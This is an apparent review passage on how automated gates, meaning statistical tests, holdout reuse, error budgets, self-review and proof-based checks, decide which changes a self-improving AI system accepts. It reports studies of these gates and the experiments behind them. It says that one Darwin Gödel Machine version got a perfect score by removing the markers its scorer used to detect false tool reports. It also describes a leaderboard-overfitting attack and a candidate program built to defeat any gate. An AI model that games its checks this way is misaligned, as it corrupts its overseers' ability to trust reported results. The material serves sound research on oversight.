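| Proposals that help | Helpful changes accepted | Harmful changes accepted | Net points per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 45 | +0.035 |
| 5.9% | 47 | 47 | 0 |
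| 2% | 16 | 49 | −0.033 |

The gate passes helpful changes at 16 times the rate of harmful ones, so the system breaks even when harmful proposals outnumber helpful ones by 16 to 1. It gains 3.5 points per hundred proposals early in a run, when there is a lot to fix, but loses 3.3 per hundred once the easy improvements are used up. Without a gate, it would lose 80 points per hundred proposals even at the start.

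A gate that passed only 1% of harmful changes would still produce gains in the last row, as long as it passed at least half of the helpful ones. Passing that many gets harder as a system improves, because the remaining improvements tend to be smaller and harder to detect. But many real proposals change nothing, and accepting one of those does little harm.

Gao and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with their greedy gate over 30 rounds. Its largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 5.0 points, compared with 0.05 for the statistical gate they propose. But the greedy gate finished 23.6 points above its starting score on average, against 24.8 for the statistical gate, and finished ahead in two of the six settings. It accepted 38–60% of the available improvements, while the statistical gate accepted only 11–21%, so the extra good updates made up for many of the bad ones.

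### Picking the luckiest candidate

A system with a true accuracy of 70% rarely scores exactly 70% on a 500-question test. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. Suppose a proposer produces 20 candidates, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and the gate accepts the one with the highest score. The largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 73.8%, almost 4 points above its true accuracy.

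If the current version is equally good and takes the same kind of test, each of the 21 systems is equally likely to score highest. Leaving ties aside, a greedy gate would then replace the current version 20 times out of 21 for no gain. The winner's illusory lead shrinks only slowly as the test grows, falling to 1.9 points with 2,000 questions. With 100 candidates and 500 questions, it rises to about 5 points.

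Real candidates are usually edited copies of the current version and answer most questions the same way. A gate can therefore compare the two versions more precisely by counting only the questions on which they differ. If they differ on 50 of the 500 questions, the typical error in the measured difference is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.9 for two unrelated systems.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested what a greedy gate does when no real improvement is available. Agents built on three small Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own prompts, and the gate scored each rewrite on the same 40 school mathematics questions. It accepted 13 to 21 rewrites per run. On 120 separate questions, 72–100% of the accepted rewrites brought no improvement. The smallest model lost 4.9 points on average over three runs. The largest lost nothing, although none of its accepted rewrites brought an improvement, so a false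 acceptance can be harmless.

PACE replaces the greedy rule with a betting test. The gate starts with one imaginary dollar, and on each question that only one of the two versions gets right, it bets half its money on the candidate. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the candidate if the money reaches $20, which can take as few as eight wins in a row. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. In the experiment where no real gain was available, the gate accepted less than one rewrite per run.

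That 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. Over 100 useless candidates, it allows up to five false acceptances on average.

### Reusing one test set

The usual protection against changes that score well by chance is a second test on held-out questions. In one run in *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026), accuracy rose by 18 points on the questions used to develop an agent's repairs, but by only 4 on the held-out ones. The held-out gate rejected many such repairs, but it accepted any that did not lower the held-out score. In one of five repetitions, it accepted changes whose effects were within the noise, and the agent ended just one point ahead.

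Held-out questions also lose their value if the proposer keeps receiving scores on them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions and see their scores on hidden answers:

1. Submit many sets of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. Combine them by taking the majority answer to each question.

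Each set of random answers that is kept agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random submissions, the combined set should score about 61%. It would still score 50% on new questions, because it contains no knowledge of the subject. A self-improving system can inflate its score in a similar way, without any intent to cheat, by combining many edits that each happened to raise the score.

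The damage comes from feedback, because earlier scores shape later candidates. If all k candidates were fixed before anyone saw a score, the largest error among their scores on a test of n questions would grow roughly as √(log k / n). With the attack, it grows as √(k / n). For 1,000 candidates, √(log k) is about 2.6 and √k is about 32.

One remedy is to reveal less about the held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, which compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ clearly, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, so that no single example has much influence on the answers. The held-out set becomes less reliable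 mainly through these noisy answers.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, the best score can improve at most about 100 times, however many candidates (k) arrive. This limits how much the proposer can learn about the hidden answers, so the worst-case error grows with a power of log k instead of √k. But the proposer gets no accurate score for candidates that fail.

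Ordinary reuse may do less harm than a deliberate attack. When Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions, they found little overfitting under the usual scoring, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking. They suggest that people who check only whether their latest entry clearly beats their best one are in effect following the Ladder.

The protection weakens if one entrant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, for a given accuracy, the Ladder needs test data in proportion to the number of accounts. A self-improving system that runs several search branches, each with its own best score, could face the same problem. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds that when an agent can keep widening the set of candidates it can reach, a gain on validation data is not enough unless that set stays limited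 relative to the data.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, go further and return only the gate's decision, with no score. The proposer can then learn about the test set only through the history of acceptances and rejections, and the possible histories can be counted. With 8 candidates per round, the gate could accept five changes in 100 rounds in about 2.5 trillion ways. Their gate, REUSE, divides a 5% error allowance among all the comparisons that any history could lead to. The required evidence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so by their formula, the smallest improvement the gate can reliably detect in the next round is about 3.6 times as large as for a single test.

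They compared gates on a loop in which a language model repeatedly modified a program that classifies forest cover. Each gate made 30 runs of 200 rounds. With a test set of 2,000 examples:

| Gate | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in all runs | Final gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if above the current version's | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 |
| 5% error allowance for each test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 |
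| 5% divided equally among all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 |

REUSE avoided false acceptances without losing accuracy, but the simplest gate made 75 mistakes and reached the same accuracy. Evidently, those mistakes were too small to cause a decline, or later changes easily made up for them. The equal division did badly because it was too strict in the early rounds, when large improvements were available. In the first round, REUSE allows 50 times as much error per comparison as the equal division does.

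### An error budget for an endless run

If a gate has a 5% chance of passing each harmful change, it has a 51% chance of passing at least one in 14 and a 99.4% chance of passing at least one in 100. To limit the total risk over an endless run, the gate must become stricter as the run continues. The chance of at least one false acceptance is never more than the sum of the chances for each change, so that sum acts as an error budget. If the sum is finite, the gate will accept only finitely many harmful changes.

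A gate that rejects everything meets that condition, so a useful gate must also keep accepting real improvements, meaning that its chances of accepting them must add up to infinity. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether one gate can meet both conditions.

Suppose the gate gives each change a score. Scores for good and bad changes follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are Δ standard deviations apart, and the gate accepts anything above a cutoff. If it accepts a fraction δ of bad changes, the fraction of good changes it accepts is

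Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With Δ = 1, a gate that accepts 5% of bad changes accepts 26% of good ones. A gate that accepts 0.1% of bad changes accepts only 1.8% of good ones.

Scrivens proves that a gate of this kind fails one of the two conditions if its false-acceptance rate δ falls as 1/nᵖ in round n, for any p above 1. The fraction of good changes it accepts is at most a constant times δ^β, where β is below 1 but can be chosen as close to 1 as needed. With p = 2, any β above one half makes these fractions add up to a finite number over all rounds, so the gate eventually stops accepting anything.

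The proof does not cover a schedule in which the rate falls as 1/(n ln² n). The budget is still finite, but the chances of accepting good changes can add up to infinity, as they do with two bell curves. A gate can therefore meet both conditions, though progress would still be very slow. Scrivens calculates that with Δ = 1, a gate that accepts on average one of a million bad changes can accept at most 87 of a million good ones, whatever schedule it follows.

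Scrivens contrasts this with about 500,000 acceptances for a "verifier", which accepts a change only if it can prove the result safe. His verifier starts from a version known to be safe and accepts any new weights within a fixed distance of it, short enough that behaviour cannot change by more than the safety margin. Any weights within that distance are therefore safe, whereas scores cannot fully separate good changes from bad ones because the two groups' scores overlap.

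The comparison favours the verifier because it counts the verifier's safe changes as good, and a safe change need not be an improvement. In a test on the small language model GPT-2, a version counted as safe if its perplexity was less than twice the original's, so a change that made the model worse could still count as a success. All 50 random changes inside the permitted distance were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it. The permitted distance was itself estimated from random probes. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the limit Scrivens derives mathematically allows about two training steps. To move further, a system needs a new proof from a new starting point.

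The ceiling of 87 also holds only if the gate never gets better at separating good changes from bad ones. In practice, a gate can use more questions. Quadrupling the number of independent questions doubles Δ, so the gate can be stricter without rejecting more improvements.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs with statistical tests and an error budget for the whole run. If the budget is 5%, test number k may use 5% / [k(k + 1)] of error. The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the terms cancel in pairs and the total never exceeds 5%.

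The system first fixes the candidate and the test, then sets aside that test's share of the budget, and only then collects new evidence. A failed test uses up its share too, and restarting the program must not reset the record of how much has been used. The candidate must not be able to alter that record, the test or the data. Under these conditions, the chance of ever accepting a change that fails to improve the measured score is at most 5%.

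Wu and colleagues give a number of questions that is enough to detect a true gain μ with probability 1 − b when the permitted false-acceptance rate is α:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/b))².

For an 80% chance of detection, this gives:

| Test number | False-acceptance rate | Questions for a 5-point gain | Questions for a 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 8,100 | 203,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 13,100 | 327,000 |
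| 100 | 0.0005% | 18,200 | 454,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 23,100 | 577,000 |

The formula is cautious, and a good paired test usually needs far fewer questions, but the proportions are still informative. The thousandth test needs less than three times as many questions as the first, while if improvements shrink from 5 points to 1, the number of questions rises 25-fold. Shrinking improvements are therefore a bigger obstacle than the shrinking budget, as long as the gate can keep collecting evidence.

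If it can't, the budget soon makes improvements hard to detect. Wu and colleagues calculated how well the best possible test could do with at most 512 observations, each +1 or −1, and an average advantage of 0.1 per observation. It would detect the improvement 62% of the time on the first test, 15% on the tenth and 4% on the fortieth. They also prove that if the strength of the evidence in each test has a fixed upper limit, the number of acceptances over an infinite run is finite. But with 512 such observations per test, the proof allows up to 2⁵¹² × 5% acceptances on average. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a proof that improvement must eventually stop can be irrelevant to any system that people will run.

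The method was tested on choosing settings for a program that calculates integrals, a problem where the true scores were known exactly. Each gate was tested in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. When a quick check on eight tasks was the only gate, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one harmful change, and the final program solved 75.8% of the tasks. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no harmful changes and reached 77.7%, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A gate with a fixed 5% error allowance per test did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine. With a stricter standard for solving a task, even the quick check made no mistakes.

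In simulations with weaker improvements, the budget did more harm than good. In one setting, it cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.95% under the fixed 5% gate to 0.15%. But it also cut the number of real improvements accepted per run from 1.30 to 0.32, and the final score was about three quarters lower. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect.

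The method has had only a short trial in training a neural network. An image classifier was trained further at a lower learning rate, and the gate compared the old and new versions on 25,000 random draws from a pool of test images. The new version alone was right on 3,941 draws and the old version alone on 954, so the gate accepted the change. The next candidate scored 0.43 points higher on development images, but in the gate's comparison it won on 401 draws and lost on 405, so the gate rejected it. This two-decision run shows that the procedure works in practice, but not how it would perform over hundreds of decisions.

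### Budgeting the share of mistakes

A gate can accept more updates if its designers tolerate some mistakes. Gao and colleagues limit the expected share of accepted updates that are bad, instead of the chance that any bad update gets through. Each acceptance raises the error allowance for later tests. With a limit of 30% and 30 rounds, the first test normally has an error allowance of 1%, and after four acceptances it rises to 5%. In their experiments, two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate accepted only three updates in 60 runs. The more permissive gate made much more progress, and only 2.78% of the updates it accepted brought no improvement.

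Its formal guarantee is much weaker than that result. An update counts as bad only if it loses at least ten points, so the guarantee would allow a long series of nine-point losses. Wu and colleagues note that earlier research on updates to medical software called this danger bio-creep, in which each version is only slightly worse than the last but the losses accumulate.

### Going back to an earlier version

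A system that saves its earlier versions can undo a mistake. In the example where 2% of proposals help, the gate accepts 16 helpful and 49 harmful changes per 1,000 proposals. Suppose later checks remove 80% of the harmful changes and 5% of the helpful ones. The system then gains 0.95 × 16 − 0.2 × 49 = 5.4 points instead of losing 33.

Those later checks need new evidence, because if a change passed a test by luck, repeating that test would mostly reproduce the lucky result. They can also compare the current version with a much older one. Twenty changes that each lower the score by half a point are hard to detect separately, but together they lower it by 10 points. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a 10-point loss takes about 1/400 as many questions as detecting a half-point loss. Comparing with a fixed old version also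 detects bio-creep, which a comparison with the previous version can miss every time.

Luck also affects the choice of which version to restore. If 20 saved versions are equally good, the highest recorded score among them is due to luck, and it overstates that version's accuracy by about 4 points on a 500-question test. Choosing by a fresh test of the saved versions is fairer.

Restoring an earlier version does not fully undo a mistake. If a harmful change entered in round 10 and fifteen good ones followed, going back to round 9 loses all fifteen. Removing only the harmful change leaves a combination that nobody has tested. Nakajima's system records every diagnosis, proposed repair and gate decision in a log that can be used to replay the run, making it easier to find where a fault entered. Wu and colleagues point out that restoring a saved version cannot recover the resources already spent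 or the opportunities that a different path would have offered.

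## Gates that share the system's errors or measure the wrong thing

More test questions make a gate less likely to accept a change because of luck. But if the gate makes the same mistakes as the system, or measures something other than the true score, it can make the same wrong decision no matter how many questions it uses.

### When a model approves its own work

Suppose a model misreads a request to round prices up and writes a program that rounds them down. If the same model writes the tests, they will probably check for prices rounded down too, and the program will pass. Chen and colleagues describe this as a general problem with tests that a model writes for its own code. The tests run mechanically, but the system writes their content, so they act as a self-gate.

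Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, worked out when a self-gate has no effect at all. Let p(c | x) be the probability that the model writes program c for task x, and r(x, c) the chance that the gate accepts it. After training on the accepted programs,

new p(c | x) = p(c | x) × r(x, c) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the share of the model's programs for task x that pass. This is the reweighting formula again, applied to each task separately. Now suppose the gate accepts every program that the model might write for task x at the same rate, κ(x). Then Z(x) also equals κ(x), the two cancel, and the new probabilities equal the old ones. Gated training has become identical to ungated training.

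For example, if 40% of a model's programs are right and the gate accepts 80% of both right and wrong programs, 320 right programs and 480 wrong ones pass out of every 1,000, so the share of right programs is still 40%. The gate's effect on that share depends only on the ratio of the pass rates for right and wrong programs, so a gate can reject most of what it checks without raising the share.

The rate κ(x) can differ between tasks, as long as each task keeps its share of the training data. Otherwise the gate skews the data towards the tasks it accepts most often.

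The theorem does not show that real self-gates reach this state, but Song and colleagues give a reason to expect it. Earlier research found that language models give higher ratings to text in their own style. As repeated training narrows a model's output, more of it has that style, so the scores may become more alike.

Their direct evidence for this is limited. One of their self-gates scored each program as good or bad and kept the top quarter, so its pass rate could not rise. Another favoured programs with low perplexity. Its pass rate rose from 16.7% to 23.5% over five rounds with SantaCoder, a small code model, but barely changed with a larger one, StarCoder2-3B. A pass rate also doesn't show whether the programs that pass are any better than the ones that fail.

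A self-gate stops improving correctness if it accepts right and wrong programs at the same average rate, even if it still favors some programs over others. For example, a gate that accepts short programs more often would make programs shorter in every round, but it would leave the share of right ones unchanged if length were unrelated to correctness.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much a self-gate helps by comparing a model's accuracy before and after filtering out the answers it judged wrong. The experiment used four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Each model trained on the answers that passed its own check, then repeated the process. Within two or three rounds, filtering added almost nothing to accuracy, and this happened about equally fast at every model size.

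The models had improved by then, so this was a plateau, not a decline. Part of the early gain for the two smaller models came from learning the required answer format, which has little to do with checking. But variety fell over the rounds, and with many attempts at each problem, the chance that at least one was right went down, perhaps because the models could not recognise rare correct answers.

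On some tasks, a model can't check its own answers well enough for a self-gate to help, even at the start. On trivia questions, filtering changed accuracy by less than one point for every model tested, since a model that lacks a fact usually can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from about 9% to 26%, but did not help smaller models in the same family. The smaller models could not reliably check a solution, even though checking a sudoku is in theory much easier than solving one.

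### How closely a reviewer must match an external one

An AI reviewer may still be good enough if its decisions stay close to those of an external gate. Song and colleagues give a limit on the damage. Let ε be the largest difference between the two gates' acceptance probabilities on any program for any task. Let z₀ be a minimum for the share of the model's programs that the external gate accepts on each task. If ε is smaller than z₀, the training distributions that the two gates produce differ by at most

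2ε / z₀.

This adds up the differences in probability over all programs. It counts each misplaced share of the data twice, once where it is missing and once where it appears, so the fraction of training data that differs is at most ε/z₀. (The appendix proves only the looser bound 2ε/(z₀ − ε), but the tighter one follows if the proof compares both gates using the external gate's pass rate as the denominator.)

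If ε is 0.05 and the external gate accepts at least half of the programs on every task, at most 10% of the training data differs. If the gate accepts only a tenth, up to half of the data can differ.

The bound loosens because a worse model produces more incorrect programs for the reviewer to accept by mistake. Suppose the external gate accepts every correct program and no incorrect ones, while the AI reviewer accepts every correct program and 5% of the incorrect ones. If half of 1,000 programs are correct, the reviewer passes 500 correct programs and 25 incorrect ones, so about 5% of the training data is wrong. If only a tenth are correct, it passes 100 correct programs and 45 incorrect ones, so 31% of the data is wrong. Training on this data could make the next model worse still, even though the reviewer's error rate on incorrect programs hasn't changed.

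Nobody can measure ε directly, because it is the largest disagreement over all possible programs. The proof also works if ε is the average disagreement on programs that the model writes, which developers can estimate by running both gates on a random sample of those programs.

Matching an external gate helps only as much as that gate does. Song and colleagues' external gates checked whether a program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. A program can easily pass these checks without solving its task. In their five-round experiments, every arm, including the externally gated ones, ended below its starting score.

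### A score that rises while the system gets worse

A fixed external gate does not change with the system, but it can have a blind spot. *The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs a series of updates that all pass such a gate while the system gets steadily worse.

In a version with ten tasks, the true score is the number of tasks that the system solves, however long it takes. The gate's score is the number it solves within a time limit. The original system solves all ten, but too slowly to earn any points from the gate. Each update speeds up the solution to one task and breaks the solution to another:

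| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Gate's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because each one raises the score by a point. It can't detect the losses because a late answer and a wrong answer both earn 0. Nobody designed the updates to deceive the gate. A stricter statistical test would accept them too, because the gains in score aren't due to chance.

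After the fifth update, the two scores are equal. Someone who compared them only then would conclude that the gate's score was accurate, even though it had moved in the wrong direction in every round.

The damage in this example is limited because the true score also counts every task solved in time, so it can't fall below the gate's score. A version that scored 10 on the gate's test would solve all ten tasks. However, for someone who needs every answer within the time limit, the gate's score is the true score, and the system has improved from 0 to 5.

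A gate that gives points for failures does not protect against decline. In one experiment in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the self-editing coding system was supposed to stop an agent from reporting the results of tools it had never run. One version got a perfect score of 2.0 without solving this problem, by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false reports.

### A program that is good only if the gate rejects it

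Better tests can remove particular blind spots, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* also proves that no automatic gate can be right about every possible update. In the proof, a program's true score is 1 if it eventually prints 1 and stops, and 0 otherwise. The current program prints 0. The gate is a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a candidate. Now consider a candidate that works as follows:

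1. It runs a copy of the gate to find out whether the gate would accept this same candidate as a replacement for the current program.
2. If the gate would accept it, the candidate prints 0.
3. If the gate would reject it, the candidate prints 1.

The candidate scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts a change that brings no improvement or rejects one that does. The candidate needs access to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

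Adding a special rule for this candidate produces a different gate, and the same construction then gives a candidate that defeats the new gate. Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate flips coins but always finishes, a computer can calculate its exact chance of accepting a candidate by working through every possible sequence of flips. If the random gate were right at least two thirds of the time on every candidate, a non-random gate that accepted whenever this chance was at least one half would always be right, which is impossible.

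Hiding the gate's code would stop a proposer from building the candidate deliberately, but the candidate would still exist. A proposer could also learn to predict a hidden gate's decisions from its past ones.

An easier goal is to find just one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one. The paper proves that this is impossible too, even for a gate that can read the proposer's code. The proposer can offer one candidate whose behaviour depends on the gate's choice and fill the rest of the list with copies of the current program.

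The theorem about single candidates is close to a much older result, Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can reliably decide a non-trivial question about what other programs do. The newer theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how often a gate will make mistakes on ordinary updates. It also doesn't rule out self-improvement. A gate can avoid every false acceptance by rejecting everything, or every missed improvement by accepting everything, but it can't avoid both kinds of error on all possible programs.

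The problem disappears once the test has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite. Suppose a program must print 1 within T steps to score a point. The gate runs each proposal for up to T steps and picks one that beats the current program, if there is one. The troublesome candidate would have to run the whole gate before printing anything, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

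Real gates generally work under limits like these, so the impossibility theorem is not their main problem. But the restored guarantee covers only the time-limited score. The ten-task example meets all the guarantee's conditions, and its gate makes no mistakes as measured by that score.

### A gate that demands a proof

A gate can also be useful without accepting every improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite its own code. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. One part works on the program's tasks while another searches through possible rewrites and proofs. The program carries out a rewrite only after finding a proof that switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search.

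The machine may find a better rewrite if it keeps searching, so it won't accept a small gain now if waiting for a larger one has a higher expected utility. A rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher and the utility function, but the machine must prove that the replacement is better according to its current utility function.

Some of these proofs could be fairly simple. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to carry out. The machine only has to prove which option has the higher utility, not calculate the exact utility of either.

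If the axioms are true, every change the gate accepts is an improvement by its own utility function. But if the axioms misdescribe the environment, or the utility function leaves out something people care about, a proved improvement can still lower the true score.

The gate also misses real improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that such a gate misses infinitely many. A program could list every provable improvement by going through all possible proofs one at a time, but no program can list every real improvement, because confirming one can require knowing that the old program would run forever without printing anything.

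Schmidhuber replies that when his Gödel machine can't prove a change is an improvement, people can't either, and that results about infinitely many cases matter little to a machine with a limited lifetime. This is a good answer to anyone who expects people to be better at finding proofs. But engineers usually adopt a change because it passed their tests, without proof that it's better. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on tests, so it can accept improvements that nobody can prove, as well as changes that only appear to be improvements.

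Fallenstein and Soares (2014) argue in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that a Gödel machine may be unable to justify even an obviously harmless rewrite. Suppose the new version would also act only on proofs and would use the same axioms. To show that the new version is safe, the old one has to show that whatever those axioms prove is true, which would imply that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

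Fallenstein and Soares argue that no proof may exist for many sensible rewrites. This is consistent with Schmidhuber's theorem, which applies only once the machine has found a proof.

Adding an axiom that everything a future version proves is true would make the system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that has to make sure a button is pressed at some point. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Waiting therefore looks safe at every step, and no version ever presses the button.

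They discuss two partial solutions. In the first, the agent starts with seven extra layers of axioms, each of which allows it to rely on proofs from the layer below. Every rewrite uses up a layer, so the agent can justify only seven rewrites. The second, more promising solution allows unlimited rewrites, but only for certain kinds of goal. One kind is a goal that a computer can check up to any given time, such as not having destroyed the world so far.

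### Correcting a gate from outside

For a gate with a time limit, *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends keeping the ordinary test short and occasionally running a larger one. In the ten-task example, the system after the second update would score 8 on a test with a long enough limit, compared with 10 for the original system. The comparison with the original is essential because, after the fifth update, the system would score 5 on the longer test too.

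Larger tests are slow. If every tenth test allows ten times as much time, it can take longer than the other nine together. A proposer might also adapt to the schedule, and it is an open question how quickly the true score could then fall. A longer time limit also doesn't help measure abilities that the test leaves out.

Another remedy is to use a different model as the judge. In *Mind the Gap*, filtering helped more when the judge was a larger model, but a larger judge takes more compute to run. A judge smaller than the system did not always help. Filtering helped less as the system producing the answers became more capable, because its mistakes were harder to detect. A fixed judge that works well early in a run may therefore stop being useful if the system improves. Song and colleagues warn that a separate reviewer may still be very similar to the model it reviews, in which case the two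 may share many errors.

Combining several checks can help even when the same model performs them all. *Mind the Gap* tested three ways of asking a model to check its answers to school mathematics problems. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the best single method raised accuracy by 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three raised it by 3.7 points. But each extra check takes more computing and can reject more correct answers.

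Developers can also train the judge along with the system, so that the judge doesn't fall behind. Chen and colleagues describe several such systems, including the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators develop together. They consider it an open question whether a self-trained judge avoids the problem of a model approving its own work or only moves it to the judge. A changing judge also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, unless someone rescores the old versions.

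It may be easier to limit what the system can change. Chen and colleagues give the example of SHARP, which lets a financial trading agent rewrite only a structured set of rules. People can read each change, compare it with the previous rules and undo it, but the agent can't make improvements that require changes elsewhere.

The impossibility theorem applies only to gates that are computer programs, so it doesn't cover human review. Human reviewers aren't necessarily reliable, though, and Song and colleagues point out that AI tools already produce code faster than people can review it. People can still check a random sample. If they review 400 of a model's programs and disagree with the AI reviewer on 20, the estimated disagreement rate is 5%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. The sample has to include rejected programs as well as accepted ones, because wrongly rejecting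 good programs also changes the training data. People also have to repeat the check with new samples as the model changes.

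## Experiments that compared gated and ungated learning

In the most direct test of the hypothesis so far, Song and colleagues retrained code models on their own programs, with several different gates and with none. The gated models declined too, which counts against the simple version of the hypothesis. Gates did much better in experiments on agents that rewrite their own instructions or memory, where the gates checked whether the agent got its tasks right.

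### Code models retrained on their own programs

The four models had between 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. In each round, a model wrote programs from a fixed pool of prompts, a gate selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection for 3,000 steps. Song and colleagues ran five rounds in each of five arms. One arm had no gate. Two used their external gates, compile and tidiness (length and repetition), and two used their self-gates, predictability (low perplexity) and self-score.

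The two main tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, pose short programming problems and run the model's answers on many test cases. These are the percentages of HumanEval+ problems solved at the start and after five rounds:

| Model | Start | No gate | Compile | Tidiness | Predictability | Self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
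| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |

And these are the percentages for MBPP+:

| Model | Start | No gate | Compile | Tidiness | Predictability | Self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 49.2 | 17.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
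| Code Llama-7B | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

All 20 runs ended well below their starting scores on both tests. The best gated run ended with about 61% of its starting HumanEval+ score, so none of these gates made a loop stable.

The gates did not reliably slow the decline either. Averaged over the four models, the self-score arm ended with the highest score on HumanEval+, 12.7% against 8.8% with no gate. On MBPP+, the ungated arm ended highest at 12.2%, while the four gated arms averaged between 8.1% and 10.5%. StarCoder2 scored higher on both tests without a gate than with the tidiness gate.

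Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the final scores of 9.8% and 12.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder correspond to 16 and 20 solved problems. Song and colleagues describe averaging over 200 attempts at each problem, but every score they report is a whole number of problems out of 164, which suggests one attempt each. Scores also varied widely from round to round. Ungated Qwen2.5-Coder scored 26.2% after the first round, against 12.2% for the compile-gated version. After four rounds, the scores were 12.8% and 13.4%. The ungated version then lost two thirds of its score in the fifth round, so nearly all of the gate's apparent benefit comes from that one round.

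More runs with different random seeds would show how much of this is due to chance. The paper lists robustness runs for two of the models, but their final scores are identical to those in the main experiment, so they don't provide a second seed.

### Why the gated models may have declined

None of these gates tested whether a program solved its task, and they barely tested whether it ran. Song and colleagues ran 500 programs from the first round of a compile-gated loop, and 12% finished without an error. Another 76% stopped because a library was missing, which the researchers counted as a pass under their looser standard. Without a gate, the figures were 6% and 49%. The compile gate kept out many broken programs, but the experiment doesn't show what a gate that tested correctness, like the ones that helped Feng and colleagues' models, would have done over five rounds.

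The training recipe itself may have caused much of the decline. Qwen2.5-Coder began at 23.8% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of harder competition problems. After one round, it scored between 2.0% and 5.3% in every arm, before errors could compound across rounds. The experiment had no arm that trained on 5,000 human-written programs with the same settings, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the recipe.

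A separate problem is that the self-gates were much stricter than the external gates, which alone might explain the self-gates' better results on HumanEval+. For the self-gates, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept the best quarter by its own measure. For the external gates, it kept writing until 5,000 programs passed, and in the fifth round Qwen2.5-Coder needed only about 5,600 attempts to satisfy the compile gate.

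### Adding outside programs and gate errors

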